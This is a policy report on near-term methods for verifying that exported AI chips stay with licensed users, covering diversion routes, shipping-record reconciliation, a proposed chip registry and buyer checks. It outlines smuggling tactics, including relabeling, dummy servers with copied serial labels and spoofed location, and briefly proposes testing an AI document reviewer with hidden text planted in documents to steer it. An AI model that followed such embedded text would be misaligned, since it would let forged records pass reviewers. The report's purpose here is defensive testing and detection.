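# Verifying AI chip export compliance with existing technology: what can be deployed within about a year

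## What has to be verified, and what can be ready within a year

AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of AI chips, mainly to keep companies in China from assembling the computing power that frontier AI models need. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers the rules, grants licenses and investigates violations.

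Once a chip has been shipped to the buyer BIS approved, the agency often cannot tell where it is or who is using it. Diversion means moving a chip, after a sale that looked lawful, to a place or user the rules do not allow. Verification means finding out whether that has happened. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) defines verification as obtaining information that determines, with high confidence, whether someone has violated the controls. Several of the ten checks the paper describes do not meet this demanding definition on their own.

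### Which chips the rules cover

Export law sorts controlled goods by classification number. Number 3A090 covers the chips, and 4A090 covers computers and circuit assemblies that contain them, so installing a chip in a server doesn't exempt it from the rule. Both classifications use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

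Take the H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. Nvidia's specification for the main server version gives 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers that are zero. The rules count operations without the shortcut, which halves the figure to 1,979. So:

TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

With 16-bit numbers the chip does half as many operations, and the product comes out the same. Multiplying by bit length is meant to put faster, less precise arithmetic on the same scale as slower, more precise arithmetic. As a rough check, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s, or about 16,000 TPP each.

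The main threshold is far below that. According to eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online text of the regulations, a chip falls under paragraph 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. The density test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine. For example, a chip with an eighth of the H100's performance, a TPP of about 1,980, is still covered if its silicon measures less than about 330 square millimeters. Paragraph 3A090.b covers a band of weaker chips below these thresholds. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as ordinary gaming cards, are exempt if their TPP is under 4,800.

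In a license application, the TPP of a server or a whole shipment is the sum of the TPPs of all its chips, according to the regulations as reprinted by CustomsMobile. For a server with eight H100s, the total is about 126,700.

Whether a chip needs a license also depends on where it is going and who is buying it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restored license requirements for several groups of countries of concern and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirms that a firm needs a license even for a data center elsewhere if the firm or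 its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved some chip exports to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200, when the buyer meets certain conditions. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain banned there. This makes verification harder, because finding a rack of Nvidia hardware in Shanghai no longer proves a violation. A verifier has to identify the chips and match them to a license.

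### How a chip reaches its user, and where it can leave the path

Nvidia designs the chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes and packages most of them. Avellar and Grunewald describe three routes from there to customers. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server makers such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, and some through distributors and resellers. There are only a few big distributors (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics), and they rarely sell to end customers. They sell to resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world. The chips end up in a data center, whose owner may use them or rent them out.

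Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. They may not ignore warning signs to avoid knowing. The foreign reseller remains liable under US law, which applies further down the supply chain than anyone's records extend. BIS can fine the reseller unilaterally, but arresting someone requires an indictment and extradition, and inspecting the reseller's books usually requires a foreign government's help.

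Chips can be diverted in transit. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that traces illicit trade, found about $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving through Vietnam, India and Malaysia toward Hong Kong and China. A stop in Vietnam looks ordinary because the country has chip-testing plants, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Other smugglers falsify shipping records, as in the case in which the Houston company Hao Global and its founder pleaded guilty to smuggling. That case involved exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*.

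Resale is a common way to evade chip export controls. Grunewald told Transformer, for *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, that a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country usually imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Because the initial import is legal, customs officers have no violation to find at that point. He said these shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

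Chips can also leave after installation. In December 2025, the news outlet The Information reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had developed a model on thousands of chips dismantled overseas and brought into China, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment. If that report is right, an inspection on the day the data center opened would have found nothing wrong.

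Finally, a customer can use chips without moving them, through remote access to someone else's data center, usually by renting the chips. In the same report, the investor Stephen Wu gave the example of chips that sit in Johor, Malaysia, in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in. BIS long left most remote access unrestricted, but the November 2026 rule now requires a license for large remote-access arrangements.

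### Location, user and use

In the Johor example, the chips are where they should be, and the company that bought them may be genuine. Only the renter's identity, and perhaps the purpose of the rental, can show whether there is a problem. Asking whether an export is compliant is therefore too blunt, so Avellar and Grunewald separate three questions. Answering one of them does little to answer the others.

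| Question | What a verifier must establish | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| End-location | This particular chip is at its authorized site, and stays there | BIS or an accredited auditor through inspections; the chip maker through network measurements |
| End-user | Who buys or rents the chip, and who owns that company | The exporter before the sale, with an auditor or BIS reviewing its work |
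| End-use | What the computing power is for, and how much a customer gets | An auditor, working from business records and the cloud provider's usage logs |

The buyer's identity, the chip's location and its use also have to be checked at different times. A seller can establish who the buyer is before shipment, but that information becomes outdated if the buyer changes ownership. Location has to be checked repeatedly for the life of the chip. There is little to verify about use until someone runs a program, and the use can change overnight.

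None of the possible checkers is ideal. BIS can legally demand documents, but it has too little money and outdated technology. Avellar and Grunewald think the $450 million the administration has requested for it for fiscal year 2027 would still leave a gap. Exporters hold the sales records and Nvidia controls the software on its chips, but these companies profit from each sale and lose track of the goods after the first resale or two. Accredited auditors, who would be private inspectors approved by BIS and paid by industry, could do most of the work without a large increase in government staff. No such auditors exist today, and BIS would first have to create the accreditation system, which many proposals in this field rely on.

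### How much smuggling there is

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". But on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold to a diverter, and said it had found no proof against Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation. He said the smuggling happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). That fairly describes the reseller layer, but he did not quantify the smuggling.

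The best available estimate, published in April 2026 by Isabel Juniewicz of the research group Epoch AI, is that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* attributes the width of that range to uncertainty about how much smuggling goes undetected and how much of the hardware in known diversion cases arrived. The figure excludes remote access and measures computing power rather than physical units. Analysts calculate "H100-equivalents" by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so one newer chip can count as two or more.

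Other estimates are harder to use. Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) cites this estimate and a figure of 276,000 chips for 2026 from another think tank, the Institute for Progress. The second figure is an assumed 4% of the chips American companies planned to produce, not a measurement.

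At the high end, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis claimed in November 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had ended up in China. The firm uses a model that tracks the production and destinations of AI chips, but it did not publish a chip count. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* estimated one by dividing the power by each chip's rating, which gives 1.5 million chips if all were B200s at 1,000 watts, or 2.1 million if all were H200s at 700 watts.

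That conversion seems to give too many chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's computing power from all sources at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Two separate methods, counting chips and working back from what Chinese AI models need, gave about the same total, but the estimate is meant to be accurate only to the order of magnitude. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so if that total is about right, 2.1 million H200s would make up three quarters of it. The number of chips would be considerably lower if the gigawatts include the rest of each server and its cooling. Some of the difference may also be real growth, because SemiAnalysis wrote almost a year after the end of the period Epoch covered.

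In October, an Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware, for its article *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, that diversion came to less than half of one percent "in recent court cases". That figure covers only the smuggling that prosecutors caught, and the dispute is about the rest. Even such a small share could still mean many chips. The same spokesperson spoke of tens of millions of Nvidia processors in service, and half a percent of 20 million is 100,000.

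Criminal cases give a lower bound on the scale of smuggling. Hao Global accounts for $160 million. In October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of the owner of Earthmade Computer over servers worth more than $300 million, and an indictment from March accuses three people with ties to Super Micro of diverting about $510 million in servers in a few weeks of spring 2025. The three cases total nearly $1 billion, though the last two are still allegations.

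Plausible estimates of chip smuggling through 2025 vary by more than a factor of five, despite serious research. The government could narrow that range only by knowing where the chips are.

### What "within a year" means

Many ideas for tracking chips would work well but need hardware that does not exist yet. Avellar and Grunewald exclude these with a three-part test. A mechanism must be able to start within about a year using existing legal authority, technology or institutions. It must have a reasonable likelihood of detecting or deterring violations. Its financial cost, the burden on companies and the amount of new infrastructure BIS would have to set up must also be acceptable.

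Because the criterion reads "and/or", a mechanism can qualify if the technology exists, even if the institution to run it does not. For example, random return requests, in which BIS would tell an owner to send in a particular chip within a day or two, need only an ordinary courier and a chip registry that links each serial number to an owner and an authorized location. BIS does not have such a registry. A mechanism fails the test if it depends on a redesigned chip or must wait for Congress. BIS can already make some checks a condition of an export license, without the Chip Security Act, a pending bill that would make location verification mandatory. Costs were weighed by judgment, without formal modeling.

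A verification tool is deployed only when it runs on the chips that matter and somebody acts on the results. Discussions of this subject most often go wrong by treating a tool's existence as enough. Researchers have prototyped a rudimentary location check on H100s that times how fast a chip answers a server at a known place, so the tool exists. Nvidia has begun to move toward deployment. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that the company had built and deployed location software called Fleet Intelligence, and KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) lists a requirement that customers use chip-tracking software among the steps Nvidia had taken in the preceding days. Because the requirement was so new, it is weak evidence of how many chips the software covers.

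Making a mechanism resist a determined evader is much harder than deploying it. Avellar and Grunewald consider three kinds of adversary: well-resourced entities with state backing, commercial buyers who hide behind shell companies, and brokers who exist only to resell to forbidden customers. They rate a mechanism "high" if all three would find it hard to evade, "medium" if a sophisticated actor can evade it, and "low" if a moderately resourced actor can do so alone. They rate export document checks "low", customer checks "medium", and on-site inspections and network-delay measurements "high".

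These ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgment, not the result of trials, and two of the "high" ones look optimistic. The Super Micro indictment alleges that the defendants set out dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers for inspectors to find after the real machines had gone to China. On network delay, Avellar and Grunewald describe how an evader with private fiber-optic lines could fake a chip's location. A state-backed buyer can afford private fiber, but a broker in a rented office probably cannot. A check that stops only the broker still makes smuggling slower and more expensive, which is the standard they argue for.

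## Supply-chain records: listing the chips and following them

To check exported chips, an inspector needs a list of how many chips the owner bought and which ones. Without it, she learns very little from counting 9,000 chips in a data center. Avellar and Grunewald note that even a vague expectation can help. If a company bought a very large number of chips and its building could not hold them, a violation is likely, though this check catches only careless diverters.

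Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the general method, which is to locate the chips at one point in time and then keep track of them. They prefer this to searching for secret data centers because the chip supply chain is narrow and because advances in distributed training, which splits the work on one model between sites, will let many data centers act as one. The list is therefore easiest to start at the factory, where nobody has yet had a reason to hide anything.

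### The papers behind one shipment

BIS has no such list, but it has, or can demand, a trail of documents that companies produce mainly to get paid and clear customs.

| Record | Who writes and keeps it | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Export license | BIS issues it; the exporter keeps it | Which parties, items, quantity and destination BIS approved |
| Purchase order | The buyer writes it; the seller keeps it | What the buyer asked for |
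| Commercial invoice | The seller | What the seller billed, to whom and at what price |
| Electronic export filing | The exporter or its freight forwarder | What the exporter declared to the government before departure |
| Air waybill (for air freight) or bill of lading | The carrier issues it; shipper and recipient hold copies | That the carrier accepted packages with this description for this route |
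| Carrier tracking | The carrier | Where and when the carrier scanned a package or container |
| Warehouse receipt | The recipient or its warehouse | What the warehouse recorded as arriving |
| Rack inventory | The data center or the chips' owner | Which serial numbers the owner lists in which rack |

Apart from the license, the electronic export filing is the only record the government receives automatically. The exporter submits it through the Automated Export System before the goods leave, and the system returns an Internal Transaction Number. This number is proof only that the system accepted the filing, not of what is in the crates. BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can see the filing.

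The filing also carries a code for the license or exception the exporter relies on. A Census Bureau notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), added codes for data center authorizations under the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so a simple program could flag any new filing that still uses those codes.

Shipping dates need checking too. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), chips already in transit when BIS published the November rule may travel under the old terms if delivery is complete within 30 days, by December 19. If a crate reaches Malaysia in early December, whether the exporter needed a license can depend on the departure date on the air waybill.

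The export filing misses many AI servers because it covers only goods that leave the United States, and those servers never enter the country. A manufacturer in Taiwan can put Taiwanese-made chips into a server and fly it straight to Malaysia. That flight generates no Internal Transaction Number, although US rules still apply to the server. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS kept a provision under which a controlled foreign-made chip stays controlled after someone builds it into a server.

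At the destination, the record a verifier wants most is the rack inventory, but the general US recordkeeping rules don't require anyone to keep one. BIS can use license applications and export filings to keep a running total of what was exported, but not to determine what is still there. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS extend the recordkeeping rules to cover inventories.

### Reconciling an order of 10,000 chips

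Suppose a server maker in California sells 1,250 servers, each with eight H100s, to a data center company in Malaysia and ships them on two flights.

| Record | Servers | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| License | 1,250 | 10,000 |
| Purchase order and invoice | 1,250 | 10,000 |
| Two export filings | 700 + 550 | 10,000 |
| Two air waybills | 700 + 550 crates | 10,000 if every crate is full |
| Warehouse receipt | 1,244 | 9,952 |
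| Rack inventory | 1,244 | 9,952 lines, with one serial number listed twice |

A reviewer first checks that the names, quantities and destinations on the purchase order, invoice, filings and buyer's end-use statement match the license. The reviewer can also check the quantity against the total processing performance in the application. For 1,250 servers at about 126,700 each, the total should be about 158 million.

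Next the reviewer compares what BIS authorized with what moved, and finds that six servers, containing 48 chips, are missing. Carrier tracking is the quickest way to narrow down the possible reasons. If it shows six crates on a later flight, the discrepancy will disappear when they arrive in a few days. If the warehouse refused six damaged machines, there should be a return waybill. If the last scan of six crates is at a transit airport, or at an address that isn't on the license, BIS should open an investigation.

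If the carrier delivered all 1,250 crates, the shortfall of six servers is harder to explain. The warehouse clerk may have miscounted, someone may have taken six servers between the truck and the shelf, or six crates may have been empty from the start. The waybill can help detect empty crates because carriers charge by weight and record it there. An eight-chip server weighs around 130 kilograms, so six empty crates would reduce the total weight by nearly 800 kilograms, unless the shipper filled them with something equally heavy.

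A reviewer who compares only totals will miss the repeated serial number, because the totals for chips received and inventory lines are both 9,952. The inventory contains only 9,951 different serial numbers, and comparing them with the seller's list shows that 49 chips are unaccounted for, not 48.

The duplicate may be a technician's mistake, such as scanning one chip twice, moving a server without deleting the old entry, or replacing a broken chip but keeping its number in the log. It could also mean that someone copied a label to hide a chip's removal. Anyone can print a label, so checking the labels can't rule this out. The owner can instead have the chips in both positions authenticate with the cryptographic keys stored inside them.

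Two companies can also list the same serial number, for example one at a data center in Johor and the other at one in Jakarta. Each company's records look correct on their own. Only someone who can see both inventories will notice the duplicate, which is the best argument for a central registry.

Software can compare 10,000 serial numbers in seconds. Collecting the original documents from carriers, warehouses and sellers takes much longer, so Avellar and Grunewald propose tracing a random sample of chips through the whole chain, as certifiers of sustainable commodities do. If a share *f* of the chips is missing and the reviewer traces *n* of them, the probability of picking at least one missing chip is approximately:

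1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 500 of the 10,000 chips are missing, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 49 are missing, the chance falls to about 25%, and raising it to 95% takes a sample of about 600. Sampling therefore works well for detecting large-scale diversion but poorly for catching a buyer who diverts a few servers from each order. The formula also assumes that a missing chip leaves some trace in the paperwork, so a sample of any size will find nothing if the buyer has forged a consistent receipt and inventory.

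How much supply-chain records prove depends on who wrote them. The buyer and seller produce the purchase order, invoice, receipt and inventory, so if they collude, four matching documents are little better evidence than one. The carrier's records are more useful because the carrier usually has no stake in the sale, but its description of the goods comes from the shipper.

BIS has the legal authority to carry out these reviews, but it is unclear how systematically it does so. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of the reading, on a platform where companies upload their documents. A language model might be needed to read a blurry scan of a warehouse receipt, or to recognize that "HGX system", "GPU server" and "computer parts" on three documents refer to the same goods, but it isn't needed to match numbers.

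BIS could run a trial cheaply by taking closed files, planting wrong quantities, altered serial numbers and substituted recipients in some of them, and counting how many of these errors the model finds and how many clean files it flags. False flags matter a great deal because BIS is short of investigators to check them. The trial should include documents with hidden text meant to steer the model, because smugglers would try that. Even a model that caught every discrepancy would pass a set of forged papers that agree with each other.

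### What a chip registry would contain

With a chip registry, investigators could look up much of what they now have to piece together. The registry should add a new entry for each event and keep the old ones. Otherwise it would show only a chip's current owner, and investigators need to know the path the chip took.

| Event | Who reports it | What the entry must contain, besides the date |
|---|---|---|
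| Manufacture | Chip designer | Serial number, model and TPP |
| Assembly | Server maker | Serial number of the server |
| Export or re-export | Exporter | License or exception, owner, owner's ultimate parent, authorized site |
| Resale | Seller, with confirmation from the buyer | New owner, its parent and the new site |
| Move | Owner | New site |
| Repair | Owner and repairer | Serial number of the replacement; where the broken chip went |
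| Scrapping | Owner | Proof of destruction, or of return to the manufacturer |

Supply-chain records usually stop at resale today. *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) describes a proposal narrower than a full registry. Companies would notify BIS within a month of starting any transaction that involves a foreign party or place and changes the location or ownership of more than 100 items under classification 4A090. BIS would keep the notices in a database.

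The threshold looks too generous. Since 4A090 covers whole computers, 100 items could be 100 eight-chip servers, and their owner would not have to report the 800 chips inside. If BIS counted one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks as a single item, 100 items would contain 7,200 chips. A smuggler could also split a large sale into several small ones to stay under the threshold. The threshold would spare companies paperwork on small deals, but uploading a file of serial numbers takes little work, whether it lists 80 servers or 800.

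Repairs create a sizable loophole, because an owner could sell working chips and report that they had failed. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, in which operators physically replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year. At that rate, an order of 10,000 chips would need 45 replacements a year, about as many as the 49 missing in the example. An owner's word should therefore not be enough to close an entry. Expensive chips that fail early mostly go back under warranty, and the manufacturer can confirm that it received them. Warranty claims could also help find chips that have been moved. A claim from Shenzhen for a chip that the registry places in Johor would be a very good lead.

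On which chips to include, *OHGOOD a coordination body for compute governance*, a proposal for an international chip register, points out that it is much easier to drop chips later than to trace and add ones that were left out. Chips already in the field are also hard to trace and add. Nvidia's sales records could supply a starting entry for most of them, but that entry may be wrong after two resales. A register that opened in 2027 would therefore be reliable for new chips long before it was reliable for old ones.

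The registry would also need rules on who can see it, because owners will not want competitors to learn how many chips they have and where. The government already keeps export filings confidential for commercial and national security reasons, and Avellar and Grunewald say that BIS would need a secure platform to share them with accredited auditors. A prospective buyer of second-hand chips needs only a yes or no on whether the seller is the registered owner. Offering that check would give honest traders a reason to keep their entries up to date.

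For *Digitizing Export Controls*, the Washington think tank CSIS interviewed officials and companies about devices that report on their own location and use. Most of the officials thought the licensing agencies lacked the staff and skills to analyze such data. Interviewees in both groups preferred that the manufacturer analyze it and report anomalies to the government. This makes sense for a stream of technical readings from thousands of machines. It makes less sense for a registry, because a registry is a small database by modern standards and only BIS can compare it with licenses and filings from every exporter.

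BIS could set up a registry without waiting for Congress, at least for chips that need a license, by making registration a license condition. *Report evaluating an AI chip registration policy* instead proposes a bill that would direct BIS to run the registry and ask for the money to do it. The funding is an advantage, but BIS can write rules quickly. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can skip the usual notice and comment period, and its November rule took effect three days after BIS released it. To enforce registration, BIS would still need a valid control number from the Office of Management and Budget, because under the Paperwork Reduction Act the government can't penalize anyone for ignoring an information request that lacks one.

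### Reporting duties that come close

The United States briefly required some foreign data centers to report their stock of chips, not just shipments. Data Center Validated End User status, which BIS created in October 2024, let approved foreign data centers receive chips without a new license for each delivery. In return, according to the Federal Register (2024), they had to report twice a year on their current inventory, when each item arrived and who received it, how they were using the computing power, and who their customers were. They also had to let US officials review the records on site. They could not re-export chips without specific authorization, and they could transfer them within the country only to another of their own authorized sites.

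The program was slow as a registry. Reports were due on July 15 and January 15, for the half-year just ended, so a chip that left on July 1 might not show up as missing until the following January 15, six and a half months later. The regulation also didn't specify serial numbers, though BIS could attach its own conditions to each approval. The program was small too, since BIS expected about ten applications. Holland & Knight confirm that the new rule removed the program, which Avellar and Grunewald, writing before November, treat as a current model for inventory reporting. The idea is still good, and BIS could put the same duties into individual licenses.

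The November rule introduced a different report, which exporters must file monthly to use the exclusion for American-headquartered buyers in Malaysia and the four other countries added with it. According to National Law Review, the report covers the parties to each transaction and their ultimate parents, the destination and any additional end users, the detailed classification, the product name and stock code, the TPP, the quantity and the date. Reports are due on the first business day of the following month, so those for late November were due on December 1.

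This is much closer to a registry than anything BIS collected before. It also covers re-exports and transfers within a country, including the flight from Taiwan that never produces an American export filing. But the listed fields don't include serial numbers, so BIS will learn that 400 servers went to Johor but won't be able to tell whether a server in Shenzhen is one of them. The reports also cover only buyers with American parent companies, which are probably not the main worry. Adding a serial number column and requiring the same report for licensed sales would cost little compared with building a new system. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027.

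In November, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a new law would make data centers disclose how much electricity they use and how many graphics processing units (GPUs) they import. GPUs are the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. The country has approved 117 data center projects, of which 55 are running, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reported that the requirement will apply only to chips under US export controls and that the government expects to bring the bill to parliament in 2027. The law may therefore not be in force within a year.

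Even a simple count of chips would be useful if the two governments compared figures. If American records showed 50,000 chips going to Malaysia in a quarter and Malaysian operators declared 42,000, someone would have to account for the other 8,000. Johari seems open to this. He has said that US authorities can ask his government for confirmation. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports him as saying that the United States should tell Malaysia which companies intend to bring chips in.

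But Malaysia's problem is with what happens to chips after they are imported, which an import count does not track. Johari said some tenants had rented data center space, imported chips and then re-exported them. A disclosure requirement for data centers may miss such tenants, because a landlord who provides only space and power may not know what is in the racks. It is also unclear whether operators will have to give serial numbers or admit inspectors.

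Electricity use is weak evidence of how many chips a site has. Ten thousand H100s at full load draw about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the server, so an inspector would have reason to question a site that claims to run that many on 2 megawatts. But idle chips draw far less, and a site that has lost half its chips can make up the difference in power use by running other machines. The Vanguard USA reports that Tom's Hardware considers it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power use alone.

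Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for anyone who exports American AI chips from the country or ships them through it, according to The Sun Malaysia's *MITI's AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres*. Investigators looking into the alleged re-exports are now checking customs manifests and declarations, and Johari said later in November that he had seen no documents showing that tenants had traded the chips. This is weak evidence that they didn't, because a smuggler can label the crates as something else and keep AI chips off the manifest.

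### Signatures and trackers

Digital signatures could make some of these records much harder to forge. A server maker signs its list of serial numbers with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the list and that it has not changed since. A buyer could then no longer hide missing machines by editing the list. But a signature does not show that the list was accurate when it was signed, so it does not protect against a dishonest employee at the server maker.

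The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, maintains a standard form of this for servers, called a platform certificate. At the factory, the server maker records the make, model and serial number of the components and signs the list. The certificate also refers to a security chip on the server's main board, which ties the list to that one machine. When the server arrives, the owner runs a program that reads the installed components and compares them with the certificate. The standard also provides supplementary certificates to record later changes, such as repairs. Dell sells such a service, Secured Component Verification, for its PowerEdge servers, which include AI machines.

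For export control, an auditor could use the certificate to check whether the eight chips that left the factory in a server are still in it, which a shipping record can't show. This matters because, in the DeepSeek case that The Information reported, the chips allegedly reached China after someone dismantled the servers abroad. The certificate must list the AI chips individually, and someone other than the owner has to see the result of the check. Manufacturers designed the system to protect buyers from tampering by suppliers, so it relies on the buyer wanting an accurate result, which someone diverting chips would not. An auditor would therefore have to run the program with trusted software or query the chips directly.

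None of this works while the server is in a crate with the power off. Network-delay checks don't work then either, so they would miss diversion in transit, as Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge. Trackers can cover part of the gap. A cargo tracker takes its position from satellites and reports it over the mobile network. A radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag is simpler and identifies a crate only when it passes a reader, such as one at a warehouse door.

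Investigators already use trackers on AI servers. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly placed them in selected shipments they considered at high risk of diversion to China, including servers from Dell and Super Micro. Much of the trackers' value depends on secrecy, because if every crate had one in a known place, a smuggler would remove the tracker and send it to the licensed address. Routine trackers would still help against theft and against brokers who don't bother to look for them, and they are cheap compared with a server that sells for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

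A registry could also narrow the gap by setting a deadline for chips to come online after delivery. For example, if the carrier delivers a chip on March 1 and it has not come online at its authorized site by April 15, the owner would have to explain why. Many explanations would be innocent, because data centers run late, often while waiting for power. But a reseller who sends chips onward within days would have to start lying much earlier, and about specific serial numbers.

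### Where liability stops

Reliable records depend on a duty to keep them, and for American companies that duty weakens at the first resale, when liability comes to depend on "knowledge". Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that a violation is highly probable, so a seller can be liable without being certain. But the seller doesn't have to track the chips if nothing about the order seems unusual.

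Sellers have little reason to collect more data, because what they learn can make later sales harder to defend. If Nvidia kept a registry and saw a reseller's chips turn up in the wrong country, it would have a warning sign about that reseller, and the next sale would be hard to defend. A company that never looked would not have that warning sign. Deliberate ignorance is no defense, but it is harder to prove that a company avoided information than that it failed to file a report. A mandatory registry would remove the advantage of not looking.

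The November rule is a partial step toward this. According to National Law Review, for transactions without a license, the exporter must now tell the recipient that a later switch to restricted remote access needs authorization from BIS. A Malaysian data center that received this notice will find it hard to claim it didn't know. The exporter must also keep records of how the data center checks its own customers. If the data center refuses to provide enough information, Holland & Knight reads the law as presuming that the exporter has knowledge, while A&O Shearman describes the refusal as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead.

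Because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can rarely see a foreign reseller's records on its own, Avellar and Grunewald conclude that document checks are practical mainly for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to prohibited customers. That leaves out the third-country resellers through whom many smuggled chips pass. Washington has some leverage over those countries' governments. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and new license requirements.

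Contracts could help track chips a little further without a foreign government's help. Nvidia and the server makers could require each buyer to register any resale and to hold the next buyer to the same terms. They could refuse warranty service and new orders to anyone who breaks those terms. A cloud company that needs next year's chips would probably comply, but these penalties wouldn't deter a shell company set up for a single purchase.

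## Checking the buyer before shipment

Losing a warranty or access to future chips won't deter a shell company set up for one purchase, so the seller has to identify it before the first shipment. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are meant to do this by establishing who the buyer is, who owns it and what it wants the chips for. Exporters already run such checks. According to Avellar and Grunewald, they mostly collect basic documents, such as an address, a date of incorporation and financial statements, and only sometimes compare them with a local business registry.

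BIS allows exporters to rely on what a customer tells them unless they notice a "red flag", an abnormal circumstance suggesting that the goods may be going to the wrong user, use or country. An exporter who notices one must ask questions. For chips, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds eleven red flags and seven checks that exporters should make, mainly on new customers.

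### From the order to a signed record

Suppose the Malaysian company that ordered 10,000 H100s in the earlier example is a new customer. The table combines BIS's guidance with the fuller check that Avellar and Grunewald propose for high-risk sales.

| Step | What the seller collects or does | Possible red flag |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Legal name, registration number, address, business license | The company barely exists online, or gives a residential address |
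| Ownership | Parent companies, beneficial owners and their shares; directors and top executives | The buyer won't say where its ultimate parent has its headquarters |
| Screening | Compares names and addresses with US restricted-party lists | The buyer shares an address with a listed company |
| Line of business | Intended use, and whether the buyer will keep, rent out or resell the chips | The recipient is a freight forwarder or a law office |
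| Site | The data center's written statement that the buyer may operate there and that it has the power, cooling and space | The data center can't confirm this |
| Signed record | The buyer's certification, the screening results and the answer to each red flag | The buyer refuses to sign part of it |

A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns a company, whether directly or through other companies. The seller therefore has to trace each shareholding up to people, a government or a listed company with dispersed shareholders. If the trail ends at a holding company with no published owners, the seller still has to find out who owns it.

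Avellar and Grunewald would screen the buyer against five sets of names. The most important for chips is BIS's Entity List, which names foreign companies and people that need a license to receive US-controlled goods. The others are the Treasury Department's sanctions lists, the Denied Persons List, the Unverified List and the Military End-User List. Searching them takes seconds, but finding no match shows only that the buyer isn't listed under the name it gave.

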